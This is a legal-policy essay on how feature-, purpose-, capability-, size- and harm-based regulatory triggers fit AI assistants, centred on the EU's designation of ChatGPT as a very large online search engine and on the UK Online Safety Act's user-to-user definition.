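# Feature-based legal triggers and how AI agents strain them

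## What a legal trigger is and how one can stop working

A legal trigger is the condition that a product, company or person must meet before a law's duties apply. Most technology statutes set out the condition in one part and the duties in another. For example, one part might cover every online service with a search function, and another might require those services to assess risks to children or take down illegal material. The search function is then the trigger, and a company whose product lacks one has no duties under that statute, however dangerous the product may be.

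Schuett's *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) splits scope into what a law regulates (its material scope), whom it regulates (personal), where (territorial) and when (temporal). New technology disrupts the material scope most directly, because that is where drafters describe the product. Schuett also separates the term in the scope clause ("this regulation applies to AI") from the definition of that term elsewhere in the text ("AI means..."). A trigger consists of both, so a legislature can change who owes duties by rewriting the definition without changing the scope clause.

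Legislatures adopted many triggers on the assumption, which seemed safe at the time, that a search engine, a messaging service and a conversational program are different products. One AI assistant may now be all three, and its developer can add or remove a function overnight with a software update.

### Five kinds of trigger

A feature-based trigger depends on how developers built a product or on the functions it offers. For example, the UK Online Safety Act covers any service that includes a search engine, meaning a function for searching more than one website or database.

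A purpose-based trigger depends on the use for which someone intends a system. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that under the EU AI Act, software that uses a language model to screen CVs and rank candidates is high-risk and carries a long list of duties. If the same model answered customers' questions about their orders, the Act would usually impose little more than a duty of transparency.

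A capability-based trigger depends on what a system can do, as shown by tests or estimated from a proxy. The EU AI Act also has one of these, which adds duties for general-purpose AI models (models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks) when their training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic.

A size-based trigger depends on a service's or company's number of users, revenue or spending. The EU Digital Services Act, for example, sets a threshold of 45 million average monthly EU users. A harm-based trigger depends on an injury or a risk of injury, whatever the product's design. Under negligence law, someone who carelessly breaks another person's leg must pay for the injury whether they were driving a lorry or riding a bicycle.

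Legislatures often combine these. A "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act must have both a feature, search, and a size.

### Why lawmakers choose features

Lawmakers usually worry about harm, but features are easier to write into a statute. An official with an ordinary account can open an app and see within a minute whether it has a group chat. The developer decides which features to include before launch, so the company can know its duties by then. Regulators also don't have to measure risk first, which matters because it may take years of research to find out whether group chats expose teenagers to harassment.

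*Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (2015) similarly notes that companies have no difficulty understanding a rule that requires a particular component. A performance standard specifies the result but not the means, so companies may have to guess which technology will produce that result, and small companies find this hardest. US government policy still prefers performance standards wherever feasible, and some regulations reduce the guesswork by listing examples of technologies that comply.

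EU law has a principle of legal certainty, and US courts can strike down a statute as unconstitutional if it is so vague that ordinary people must guess at its meaning. Schuett derives six requirements for a legal definition from these principles and from good drafting practice. A definition must not cover too much or too little, it must be precise and understandable, and it should be practicable (easy to apply with the information people normally have) and flexible enough to survive technical progress. Features tend to be precise, understandable and practicable, but they have trouble covering the right cases and adapting to technical progress.

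### Over-inclusion, under-inclusion and the alternative of a standard

A legal trigger uses a feature as a proxy for a danger, and the two never match exactly. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, in *Playing by the Rules* (1991), treated this as a property of rules in general. A rule has a purpose, but it applies to a class of cases that only usually bears on that purpose. For example, a restaurant that bans dogs to give its diners peace will turn away a quiet dog and admit noisy guests.

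The rule is over-inclusive when it turns away the spaniel, because its purpose gives no reason to exclude that dog. It is under-inclusive when it admits the shouting guests, because its purpose does give a reason to exclude them. Let *C* be the products that meet a trigger and *G* the products that lawmakers meant to reach. Over-inclusion is everything in *C* and outside *G*, and under-inclusion is everything in *G* and outside *C*. Narrowing the trigger tends to shrink the over-inclusion and enlarge the under-inclusion. H. L. A. Hart's example of a ban on vehicles in a park has the same difficulty. Read broadly, the ban stops ambulances and perhaps prams, and a judge can't work out how to narrow it from the word "vehicle" alone.

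Lawmakers could instead write a standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed" in place of "drive no faster than 50 kilometres an hour", and let courts decide afterwards what counts as reasonable. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of the two approaches. Rules usually cost more to create, because someone must work out their content in advance, while standards usually cost more to use, both for people deciding how to act and for the adjudicator who later judges them. People are also more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out what it requires. Rules therefore seem the better choice where many people often face similar cases.

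Kaplow also distinguishes when a law gets its content from how detailed that content is. A speed limit with a dozen adjustments for weather and vehicle weight is still a rule, and it may fit the danger rather well. So some of the misfit that people blame on rules comes from their simplicity. But a detailed rule for software may not stay useful long enough to justify the expense of drafting it if products change every few months.

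### The dispute over technology-neutral drafting

Lawmakers often respond to changing products by drafting laws that name no technology. Law professor Paul Ohm, writing in the Texas Law Review's *Law at the Intersection of National Security, Privacy, and Technology* (2010), defines technology-neutral provisions as those that refer to purposes, effects, functions and other general characteristics, and technology-specific provisions as those that refer to particular types or classes of technology. The US Pen Register Act, which governs the recording of whom people call, once applied only to devices that identified the numbers dialled on the telephone line they were attached to. In 2001 Congress replaced that wording with "dialing, routing, addressing, or signaling information", which also covers the internet.

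By this definition, a feature-based trigger can be fairly neutral. "A function for searching more than one website" applies whether an index or a language model does the searching. It is still more specific than a trigger based on harm. Most laws fall somewhere on a spectrum of neutrality, and *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* (Reed, 2007) observes that people who recommend neutrality use the word in several different senses.

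In *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, Koops (2006) argues for a qualified neutrality, in which legislation abstracts from concrete technologies only as far as this helps it last and still leaves enough legal certainty. These two aims conflict, and the right balance depends on the goal of the law, how fast the technology is changing, how urgently people need certainty and how much room courts have to interpret the law. Koops recommends open-ended wording, legislation at several levels, and a mixture of abstract and concrete rules that lawmakers evaluate periodically.

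Ohm attacked the principle of neutrality in surveillance law, first disputing the argument that neutral laws treat like cases alike. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 treated calls carried by radio, including satellite, differently from calls carried by wire. As traffic moved to fibre-optic cable, intelligence agencies had to follow heavy procedures to intercept foreigners' calls that they could have taken from a satellite with almost none. Officials called the distinction an accident of outdated technology, and in 2008 Congress removed it for foreign targets. Ohm replies that some differences between technologies deserve different treatment, so a legislature has to look at the facts, which were disputed in this case. Officials said that almost all transoceanic calls in 1978 had gone by satellite. David Kris, later an assistant attorney general, found this exaggerated because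 undersea cables had also carried large volumes. Ohm leaves open which history is right, and suggests that Congress may not have pressed the question because neutrality seemed to make it unimportant.

Another argument for neutrality is that technology changes faster than legislatures can act. Ohm responds with the example of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994, which requires telecommunications carriers to build networks that police can wiretap. Congress had digital telephone switches in mind but used neutral language. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission extended the law to broadband and internet telephony, and a federal appeals court upheld the extension. The law had kept up, but it now covered services about which Congress had gathered hardly any evidence. A third argument is that legislators understand technology too poorly to name it. Ohm points out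 that a neutral surveillance law leaves the executive to decide which technologies it covers, even though such laws exist to restrain that branch.

Ohm even sees a virtue in laws that go out of date. A technology-specific statute has what he calls a technology sunset, which means it lapses when people move to a new technology and the government must then return to the legislature. The argument depends on some other protection remaining in force in the meantime. For surveillance, that is the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. The argument is weaker for laws that restrain companies. If a chatbot statute lapses because chatbots have changed, people may be left with only general consumer and injury law, or perhaps less.

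Copyright gave rise to a parallel argument. The US Copyright Act of 1976 protects works in any medium "now known or later developed", and Greenberg (2016), in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality*, found four faults in that approach, which Linford (2016), in *Improving Technology Neutrality through Compulsory Licensing*, sets out and largely accepts:

- Congress cannot predict what it will cost to apply old law to new technology.
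- The law has a wide border of doubtful cases, and Congress leaves them to litigation because it supposes that neutral laws need no updating.
- Judges bring technology back in. Napster, Aimster and Grokster all let people download music without paying, yet courts used different grounds of liability for them, partly because the systems differed in design.
- Neutrality can favour established businesses over newcomers.

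Greenberg proposes that Congress list categories of covered technology and that an expert agency decide whether a new product is substantively equivalent to one of them. Most products that fit no category would be subject to a licence fee set by the agency. Linford objects that this would replace one uncertain boundary with many, because courts would have to compare each new technology with several categories at once. The objection is especially strong for AI assistants, which are already near the boundaries of several categories. The critics have shown that technology-neutral drafting has drawbacks, but not that a list of technologies would work better for products that change this quickly.

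### Whether a law can define AI

Casey and Lemley (2020), in *You Might Be a Robot*, doubt that robots and AI have a correct definition at all. They argue that any wording lawmakers choose will soon be too broad, too narrow or irrelevant. They cite a California law on social media bots so broadly worded that it might count a person with a smartphone as a bot, and federal vehicle safety standards that are written for human drivers and so could exclude automated ones, even if those are the best drivers on the road.

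Their main advice is to regulate "verbs, not nouns", meaning behaviour instead of things. Where the law must tell robots from people, courts should decide case by case, guided by six functional criteria. If a definition is unavoidable, regulators rather than legislators should write it, and it should be short-lived.

The advice works well for prohibitions. A law against buying concert tickets in bulk to resell them does not need to define a bot. It works less well for preventive duties, because a duty to test a product before release must apply before the product has behaved in any way, so someone has to define the class of products it covers.

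Schuett agrees that "AI" is the wrong term, quoting Casey and Lemley's remark that the law needs rules on unsafe driving, whether or not the car is a robot. Existing definitions of AI cover game-playing programs that need no regulation. Some require a system to achieve its goals, which would exclude a self-driving car that fails to recognise pedestrians. Many also define machine intelligence by comparison with human intelligence, which is itself a disputed idea. Schuett instead proposes defining a law's scope by the sources of risk: the technical approach (how developers made the system), the application (what people use it for) and the capability (what it can do).

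In Schuett's admittedly subjective assessment, triggers based on techniques, applications or capabilities are all precise, understandable and practicable. Only those based on applications avoid over-inclusion, and none of the three avoids under-inclusion, because risk seldom has a single source. Triggers based on capabilities should still work as technology changes, but nobody knows how long today's techniques will remain in use. The remedy is to combine elements. For example, a rule could cover facial recognition systems that police use and that developers built with supervised learning (learning from labelled examples).

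Combining elements makes a definition less over-inclusive, but each added element gives developers another way to avoid it. For example, a company that trained its face recogniser without labelled examples would escape the rule just mentioned, and the police could use the product as before. None of Schuett's six requirements concerns how easily a developer can avoid a definition.

The history of the EU AI Act partly fits this analysis. The Commission's 2021 proposal combined a list of techniques with a list of high-risk uses, and Schuett called the term "AI" in it an empty shell. The definition in the adopted Act, which Nannini and colleagues quote, covers machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions, and it names no technique. The list of uses remains and plays a large part in determining which systems the Act regulates.

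### AI agents and a product in six versions

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal with limited human involvement. It uses tools, meaning outside software such as a browser, a database or a payment service. In a typical agent, the model breaks the goal into smaller tasks and requests a tool. The surrounding software runs the tool and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step. This loop continues until the task is done or the agent hands it to a person.

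Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared eleven official and academic frameworks and concluded that their definitions confuse the power of a model with this arrangement around it. In their sense, a very advanced model that only writes text has no agency, while a smaller, older model in a loop with permission to change a database has a great deal. Rules aimed at the most advanced models would therefore cover systems that pose no special risk from agency and miss some that do.

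The EU AI Act has no category for agents. Nannini and colleagues regard this as deliberate, since an agent meets every element of the Act's definition of an AI system. They find that its duties depend on where it operates, what outside actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect. Osmond and Jego see a defect, because the Act relies on an intended purpose and an agent works out its own steps as it goes. The two positions concern different stages, because it is easy to show that an agent is an AI system but much harder to fix its purpose in advance when it will take on whatever its user asks. That purpose decides whether the high-risk duties apply.

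An imaginary assistant makes such questions easier to test. It exists in six versions:

1. Chat only: a user types and the assistant replies from what its model learned in training.
2. Live web search: the assistant also looks up current pages and draws on them.
3. Group chat and sharing: several people talk with the assistant in one thread and pass its answers to one another.
4. Memory and a persona: the assistant remembers earlier conversations and keeps a name and a character.
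5. Image and voice output: the assistant is multimodal, meaning that it handles more than one medium, and replies with pictures and speech as well as text.
6. A browser and payment tools: the assistant is an agent that can fill in forms and buy things.

Every other version is the chat-only assistant with one addition, so any change in its legal position must come from that addition. All six may use the same underlying model. Commercial assistants often combine several of these additions.

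### Mismatch, blurring and avoidance

Trigger decay occurs when a trigger becomes worse over time at picking out the products its drafters meant to regulate. Its wording stays the same while the products change, so the sets *C* and *G* diverge. The term excludes triggers that picked out the wrong products from the start because of a drafting mistake.

In a mismatch, the harm occurs without the feature that triggers the law. Suppose lawmakers worry that teenagers are being encouraged to self-harm on forums, so they regulate services on which one user's content reaches another. The chat-only assistant could encourage self-harm in the same way with no second user involved. Refining the definition of a forum would not help, because the feature no longer identifies which services pose the danger.

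Blurring occurs when one product spans several categories. An assistant with both web search and group chat could quote a web page to six friends in one thread, and the quotation might count as a search result, a message, or both. A similar problem arises in copyright law, where a US appeals court accepted in 2010 that a single transmission could be both a stream and a download, which involve different rights. Lawmakers can apply the duties of every category that fits or decide which category takes priority.

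Avoidance means redesigning a product to escape a trigger while leaving the danger in place. If a law covered only chatbots with a human name and character, the developer of the version with memory and a persona might delete the name and keep the memory, the warmth and the daily check-ins. A developer who removes a dangerous function because a law made it expensive is not avoiding the law in this sense, because the change serves the law's purpose.

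### When a trigger has held up

A legal trigger still works if it covers the products lawmakers intended, excludes others, is hard to avoid, and has not needed amending to stay that way. Excluding other products matters because a law that covered all software would miss nothing but would be useless as a trigger.

How hard it is to avoid a trigger depends on what the developer must give up. Removing payment tools from an agent marketed for its ability to shop for people would destroy most of its value, while a developer who renames a persona gives up almost nothing.

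Amendment is the most debatable of the criteria. The telephone-line wording of the Pen Register Act fails it, because Congress had to rewrite the definition in 2001. Ohm might count that as a success, since the old wording sent the question back to elected legislators. But the benefit depends on legislators acting promptly, and people may go without the statute's protection for years before they amend it. An update that a regulator makes under a power in the original law differs from an amendment, because the drafters foresaw the change and provided for it.

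## Search as a trigger

Both the UK Online Safety Act and the EU Digital Services Act use search as a trigger. The EU settled its definition in 2022, before ChatGPT's public release. In August 2026 the European Commission applied that definition to ChatGPT, making it the first chatbot subject to the Digital Services Act's strictest duties.

### Two definitions of a search engine

To count as a search engine under the Online Safety Act, a service must let users search "more than one website and/or database", according to *Overview of regulated services*, guidance from Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the Act. A site that compares fares from several airlines meets this definition, but a shop's search box that covers only its own catalogue does not. The Act's duties can apply to small companies too, provided the service has links with the UK.

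Article 3(j) of the Digital Services Act defines a search engine more narrowly than UK law does. According to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, a service qualifies only if users can search "in principle, all websites", or all websites in one language, with a query on any subject. It may return results "in any format". An assistant that searched twenty medical databases would therefore be a search engine in the UK but not in the EU.

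The words "in principle" allow for gaps in coverage. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, note that Google indexes about 400 billion documents out of trillions and is still unquestionably a search engine. So ChatGPT doesn't fall outside the definition just because some publishers block its crawler.

The EU definition also requires an "intermediary service", which broadly means one that carries or stores other people's information. The Act lists three kinds: mere conduits, which transmit information; caching services, which store it briefly to speed up transmission; and hosting services, which store it at a user's request. Article 3(j) calls search engines intermediary services, but they are not on the list. Much of the legal argument about ChatGPT came from this omission.

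### Search off, search on and search unasked

With search off, the imaginary assistant answers only from what its model learned in training. Ofcom's guidance treats a standalone AI tool as a search service if it provides "live" internet results. This version provides none, so it has no search duties in the UK, whatever it tells its users.

Lorente and Gardhouse argue that EU law could cover even an assistant with no conventional index, and that excluding it on that ground would put form above substance. Training compresses much of the internet into a model's parameters, and they cite research by Hernandez and colleagues (2024) showing that, for many factual questions, a model's internal computations approximate a lookup. People also use the assistant's answers for the same purpose as search results.

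The argument is hard to reconcile with the wording. An offline model doesn't search any website when a user asks it a question, and it can't find a page published yesterday. Lorente and Gardhouse also rely on recital 119 of the EU AI Act, an explanatory passage about how the Digital Services Act applies to chatbots. But under the recital, AI systems may provide search engines "to the extent that" a chatbot searches in principle all websites and adds the results to its existing knowledge. The recital therefore treats the search as separate from existing knowledge, which suggests that answers from that knowledge alone don't qualify.

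Turning search on satisfies both definitions. Ofcom gives the example of a tool that answers a health question with live results from advice websites and patient forums. The EU definition covers results in "any format", which includes a paragraph of prose. The developer does not need its own index. Ofcom regulates "downstream" search services, which buy access to another company's index, and OpenAI uses outside search providers for ChatGPT in a similar way.

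An agent that searches without being asked is harder to classify. Suppose a user tells the version with a browser and payment tools to book dinner for six on Friday. The agent writes its own queries, reads a dozen restaurant pages, books a table and reports the time and address. Both definitions describe a user who enters a search request, but this user only gave an instruction. Article 3(j), though, covers a "phrase or other input", which could include an instruction. The Commission also treated ChatGPT as a search engine even though ChatGPT already decides when to search.

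The agent's output fits the definition less well than its input does. A search engine under Article 3(j) returns results containing information about what the user requested, whereas this agent returned a booking. It would come much closer to the definition if it also listed the restaurants it had considered. This difference won't decide whether the law applies to most commercial assistants, because they also search when asked, but it could for an agent sold only to complete tasks.

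### How ChatGPT became a search engine in law

In 2023, when the debate began, Mathias Vermeulen and Laureline Lemoine, of the Brussels consultancy AWO, argued that the Commission could treat ChatGPT as a search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, recall that OpenAI was then about to release a version with web access, which would let people search in principle all websites.

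Others doubted that ChatGPT was an intermediary at all. Lorente and Gardhouse recount Hacker, Engel and Mauer's (2023) argument that a hosting service stores information its users provide, whereas a language model writes the text itself. Hacker and colleagues relied on a 2011 judgment involving eBay, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a host can lose its legal status if it stops being neutral, for example by promoting users' content. A company whose model generates the content intervenes even more than a host that promotes it.

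Botero Arcila (2023) accepted that search engines don't fit squarely into any of the three kinds of intermediary. Hosting seemed the closest, because ChatGPT stores users' queries. Lorente and Gardhouse build on this to claim that all search engines are hosting services. They add that ChatGPT is also partly an online platform, because paying users can build and publish custom versions of it, called custom GPTs.

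These positions concern different material. Users provide their prompts and OpenAI stores them, so it is plausible to call ChatGPT a host of prompts. Hacker and colleagues were writing about the answers, which users don't provide and which cause most of the concern. If storing prompts is enough to make a company an intermediary, the Act can apply to it, but the classification has little to do with the risk.

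The question became practical in October 2025, when OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had 120.4 million monthly users in the EU. That was above the 45 million at which the Commission can designate a search engine as "very large", and it began to assess the figures. The law professor Joan Barata said in *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA. What Does That Mean?* (Jahangir, 2025) that ChatGPT fitted none of the three kinds of intermediary and that only some of its features were strictly search.

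Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued the opposite: Article 3(j) should be read functionally, so that a service that retrieves and summarises web information is a search engine whatever its technical design. The Commission had recently taken a functional approach to "provider" when it fined the social network X. The article also relied on the risks that chatbots pose to the media and to public debate. This argument is weaker, because designation depends on the definition and the number of users. Companies must assess systemic risks after designation, so those risks can't establish that a product is a search engine.

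On 10 April 2026 the Commission confirmed that it was still assessing ChatGPT, according to Reuters' *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act* (2026). Later that month OpenAI published a new figure of 159.1 million. On 31 August the Commission decided that ChatGPT was a very large online search engine. It also designated two very large online platforms that day, Reddit and Roblox.

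In the two sentences of reasoning quoted by Pinsent Masons, the Commission says that ChatGPT responds to prompts and queries, "including by searching the web", and is therefore a "hybrid service" that qualifies as an online search engine. This settles that a product can do other things and still be a search engine. The reasoning does not resolve which kind of intermediary ChatGPT is, so the dispute between Hacker and colleagues and Botero Arcila continues.

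Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, suggests a reason for avoiding the platform label. Platform law includes a safe harbour that protects companies from liability for content users upload, and applying it to a chatbot would imply that the model's answers were someone else's material. The two labels may differ less than this suggests, because Article 3(j) also makes a search engine an intermediary. The Act's liability protections apply to intermediaries, so OpenAI might still try to claim one of them.

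The companies have four months from notification, until January 2027, to comply with the additional duties (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Some press reports, including Stanciuc's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026), gave the end of November as the deadline. OpenAI must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those to elections, children and users' mental wellbeing. It must also pay for yearly independent audits, give approved researchers access to data and keep a public archive of its advertisements. Fines can reach 6% of global annual revenue.

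Jahangir reports that one of these duties requires OpenAI to carry out a new risk assessment whenever it deploys a function likely to have a critical impact on systemic risks. This duty is well suited to software that changes often, because the yearly assessment alone would miss many updates.

### Who counts as a search user

Search engine providers must count their own average monthly users in the EU and publish the figure at least every six months. The count covers what the Act calls active recipients, people who submitted a query and saw information that the search engine had "indexed and presented". PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) points out that the Commission reproduces the companies' figures without endorsing their methods. The Commission can assess those methods itself.

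OpenAI counts only users of what it calls ChatGPT search. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* reported the figure for March 2025, when the service was still just below the threshold. The figure of 159.1 million covers the six months to March 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A “Very Large Online Search Engine” In The EU* (2026). OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives the latest count.

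| Six months ending | Average monthly search users in the EU | Fall needed to reach 45 million |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 41.3 million | Already below |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million | 63% |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million | 72% |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million | 76% |

The 72% is the excess over the threshold divided by the total, (159.1 − 45) / 159.1 = 0.717. The number of searches would probably have to fall by more than that, because a person counts toward the total after a single search in the month. Suppose everyone sends 30 prompts a month and each prompt has a one-in-ten chance of setting off a search. Then 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%, of people get at least one search. To cut that share by 72%, OpenAI would have to reduce the chance to roughly one in a hundred, which means removing about 90% of the searches. Even then, the Commission can end a designation only after a service has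 stayed below the threshold for a year.

Lorente and Gardhouse would count every ChatGPT user, because the model decides when to search and any user's prompt might lead to a search. ChatGPT passes the threshold under either method, but the choice could be decisive for a rival with 60 million users in the EU, of whom 30 million received an answer based on a search. OpenAI's method seems closer to the text, since a person whose prompts never led to a search has seen no indexed information.

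Agents could make the count less reliable. A user who asks an agent to book dinner may see only a time and an address, so it is doubtful that they have seen indexed information, even though the agent read a dozen pages. If people increasingly delegate tasks to agents, the number of counted users could fall while searching increases.

### Whether the designation covers answers written without a search

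Vermeulen and Lemoine describe the 159.1 million search users as only a portion of ChatGPT's users in the EU, and many answers involve no search. In Stan's example, a request to name local election candidates should now be covered, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not be, although either could contain misinformation. MLex reported in December 2025 that a cross-party group of EU lawmakers had asked the Commission whether search and conversation were one service or two, and whether separating them would leave a regulatory gap.

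The argument for covering the whole product can be set out in steps:

1. The Commission designated ChatGPT, and did not limit the designation to its search function.
2. Article 34 of the Act requires the provider to assess risks from the design or functioning of the designated service and its "related systems".
3. The chat function is part of the designated service or, failing that, a related system.
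4. OpenAI must therefore assess the risks of answers that ChatGPT writes without searching.

The name in the designation supports this reading. In Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, the legal scholar Marco Bassini notes that OpenAI crossed the threshold because of its search users, but the Commission's designation refers simply to "ChatGPT". He considers it unsettled whether the duties apply to the whole service or only to the features that resemble a search engine.

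Earlier designations suggest that designating an app by name does not necessarily cover every feature in it. Vermeulen and Lemoine recall that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social networking component and not for its messaging service. PPC Land reports that in January 2026 the Commission designated WhatsApp because of the 51.7 million users of Channels, its broadcasting feature.

Snapchat users, however, can tell whether they are sending a private message or looking at public posts, while in ChatGPT the same model writes every answer in the same window and chooses when to search. A user might ask for a list of candidates, which sets off a search, and then ask which of them has the best housing policy. The model could answer the second question from the pages it has already retrieved, without searching again, so any line between search and chat would divide a single conversation.

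The remaining step depends on what "related systems" means. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as a related system in its own right. On a narrower reading, the phrase covers only systems that help deliver the designated service, such as the software that ranks sources or selects advertisements. The wider reading would weaken the Snapchat precedent, because a messaging function inside a social network is also related to that network in the ordinary sense.

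Even the narrower reading would include the language model, since it writes the answers that follow a search. The Commission told Jahangir in 2025 that a large language model could be in scope if a company integrated it into a designated service. OpenAI may have to examine how the model was trained and how it selects sources, and a correction to the model would usually also affect its other answers. Natali Helberger, a professor of information law, told Jahangir that researchers' right to data might even extend to training data or model weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

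The two readings differ most over harms that arise only in conversation. Suppose a teenager talks to the assistant about self-harm every night for months, and the assistant never searches the web. Bassini expects the Commission to be able to require safeguards for users' mental wellbeing, possibly including emergency mechanisms. Under the wider reading, it could require them in this case. Under the narrower reading, OpenAI could reply that the risk did not come from its search engine or anything that supports it. The Snapchat precedent gives that reply some support, but the reply is less convincing than it would be for a separate messaging service because search and conversation share a model and a window.

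UK law deals with mixed products more explicitly. Ofcom tells providers to work out which parts of their services the Act regulates, and says sometimes only a peripheral part will be in scope. This guidance makes it clearer that the Act can regulate one part of a product without regulating the rest, but someone still has to decide where search stops and chat begins.

### Court challenges and the Digital Markets Act

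Amazon and Zalando both challenged their designations in the EU courts, but OpenAI does not appear to have done so. Companies normally have two months and ten days from notification to file a challenge, so OpenAI's deadline probably passed in November 2026. OpenAI would also have struggled to deny that ChatGPT contains a search engine, because it has treated ChatGPT as subject to the Act's general search engine duties in its transparency reports since 2024. A dispute over how much of the product the duties cover seems more likely, and could arise once the Commission starts enforcing them.

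The designation may also have consequences under the Digital Markets Act, a separate EU law restraining powerful "gatekeeper" companies. That law has no category for generative AI, but it covers online search engines, and Vermeulen and Lemoine write that a gatekeeper designation for ChatGPT "no longer looks far-fetched". The test for gatekeepers is stricter. According to PinMeTo's *EU weighs ChatGPT as a Digital Markets Act gatekeeper*, the quantitative thresholds include 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, and a company must offer the service in at least three member states. PinMeTo, which sells marketing software, also wrote that the Commission was already assessing ChatGPT under this law. The Commission does not appear to have confirmed this, and PinMeTo may have confused the two Acts. When the Commission designated ChatGPT in August, the Digital Markets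 Act did not cover OpenAI.

A company can also benefit from being classified as a search engine. According to Search Engine Journal, the Commission decided in July 2026 that chatbots with search functions could qualify for access to Google's search data if they met the Digital Markets Act's definition of a search engine. An AI company that redesigned its assistant to avoid that classification might therefore give up valuable data as well as a popular feature.

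### Neutral wording and its limits

Vermeulen and Lemoine say the designation confirms the Digital Services Act's technological neutrality, or at least its ability to cover services that did not exist when legislators wrote it. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* similarly points to a willingness to apply the Act beyond traditional platforms. The Act's wording supports this reading, because a definition requiring a list of links would have excluded ChatGPT, whereas "results in any format" covered it without an amendment.

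But Article 3(j) still requires a search, even though it is neutral about how a search engine works and what its results look like. If OpenAI had never given ChatGPT web access, the chatbot could have had 200 million EU users and remained outside the search category. The risks that OpenAI must now assess, such as those to children and mental wellbeing, would still have existed, so the trigger and the risks are mismatched in the sense used earlier.

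Some of the duties also fit chatbots awkwardly. Designated services must offer at least one recommendation system that doesn't rely on profiling, which means using personal data to predict what someone wants. Bassini points out that it is unclear when a chatbot has a recommendation system. If the term included answers that ChatGPT adapts to a user's past conversations, the duty could affect a central part of the product. Ohm's objection to neutral surveillance laws applies here too, because legislators writing for search pages in 2022 had little chance to consider how the same duties would affect a chatbot.

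Neutral wording didn't make the process especially fast, either. OpenAI reported a figure above the threshold in October 2025, and the strictest duties begin about fifteen months later, in January 2027. Between those dates, its reported number of EU search users rose by more than half.

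## User-to-user communication as a trigger

An assistant that never searches the web can still come under the UK Online Safety Act if it lets its users communicate with one another. Parliament chose this trigger with social media in mind, and it fits chatbots badly.

### The definition and its exemptions

Under section 3 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, a user-to-user service is an internet service on which one user may encounter content that another user generated, uploaded or shared there. A function that allows sharing is enough, even if nobody has used it yet, and the proportion of shared content does not matter. A shop's website with one customer forum therefore qualifies, although the duties may apply only to the forum. Ofcom estimates that the Act as a whole covers more than 100,000 services.

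Schedule 1 to the Act exempts a service if the only content that users can exchange on it is of these kinds:

- emails;
- SMS and MMS messages, which are ordinary text and picture messages between phone numbers;
- live one-to-one voice calls, as long as no recording, video or text is involved;
- comments, reviews, likes and ratings on the provider's own content, such as the comments below a newspaper article.

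Other exemptions cover companies' internal tools and many services of public bodies and schools.

Under section 55 of the Act, content that a user generates, uploads or shares using an automated tool counts as that user's content. The section also treats a bot as a user in its own right if its functions include interacting with user-generated content and neither the provider nor anyone acting for the provider controls it. So a spam bot that an outsider runs on a dating site is a user of the site, but the site's own help bot is not.

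Section 3 settles how to classify a product that has both a search engine and contact between users. The product is a user-to-user service unless all its user content is of the exempt kinds, in which case it is a search service. A user-to-user service with a public search engine is a "combined service" and has both sets of duties. An assistant with web search and group chat would be a combined service.

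### Why lawmakers chose contact between users

*The Online Safety Act* (Woodhouse, 2026) lists social media platforms, forums, message boards and dating apps as typical services under the Act. The company behind such a service writes almost none of what people read there. The danger comes from other users, such as an adult who befriends a child in order to abuse them, or strangers who pass on a video about self-harm. These people may be anonymous or abroad, while the company can see the whole service and influence how far a post spreads. It therefore made sense to put the duties on the company and to make contact between users the trigger for them. City AM's *Grok scandal exposes Online Safety Act flaws* similarly describes a model in which platforms host content, users post it, and regulators step in when harm occurs.

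The exemptions only partly fit this reasoning. A live voice call can't spread to thousands of people, but anyone can forward an email as easily as a message in an app.

Rei-Anderson (2026), in *Grokking the Online Safety Act*, argues that the whole Act, including its duties as well as its trigger, is built around limiting the dissemination of content. For example, providers must consider "how easily, quickly and widely content may be disseminated" when they assess risks. The Act became law in October 2023, nearly a year after ChatGPT's release, but Rei-Anderson finds that it mainly reflects concerns from before generative AI. A chatbot's developer, unlike a forum's owner, supplies the software that writes the harmful text, and that text may never spread.

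### Ofcom's reading

Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024) followed several distressing cases. An American teenager had died after developing a relationship with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character, and users of a chatbot platform had made imitations of Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey, two British teenagers who had died. In the letter, dated 8 November 2024, Ofcom identified three functions that make a chatbot service a user-to-user service:

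- Group chat: several people can interact with the chatbot at the same time.
- Sharing: users can pass the chatbot's text, images or videos to other users. It doesn't matter whether the chatbot is the main product or a small part of a social network.
- User-made chatbots: users can create a chatbot, perhaps with the persona of a real or fictional person, and make it available to others.

Ofcom added that everything a user-made chatbot produces is user-generated content. Rei-Anderson calls this questionable because section 55 requires content to reach "another user", and a reply in a private conversation with a bot probably would not.

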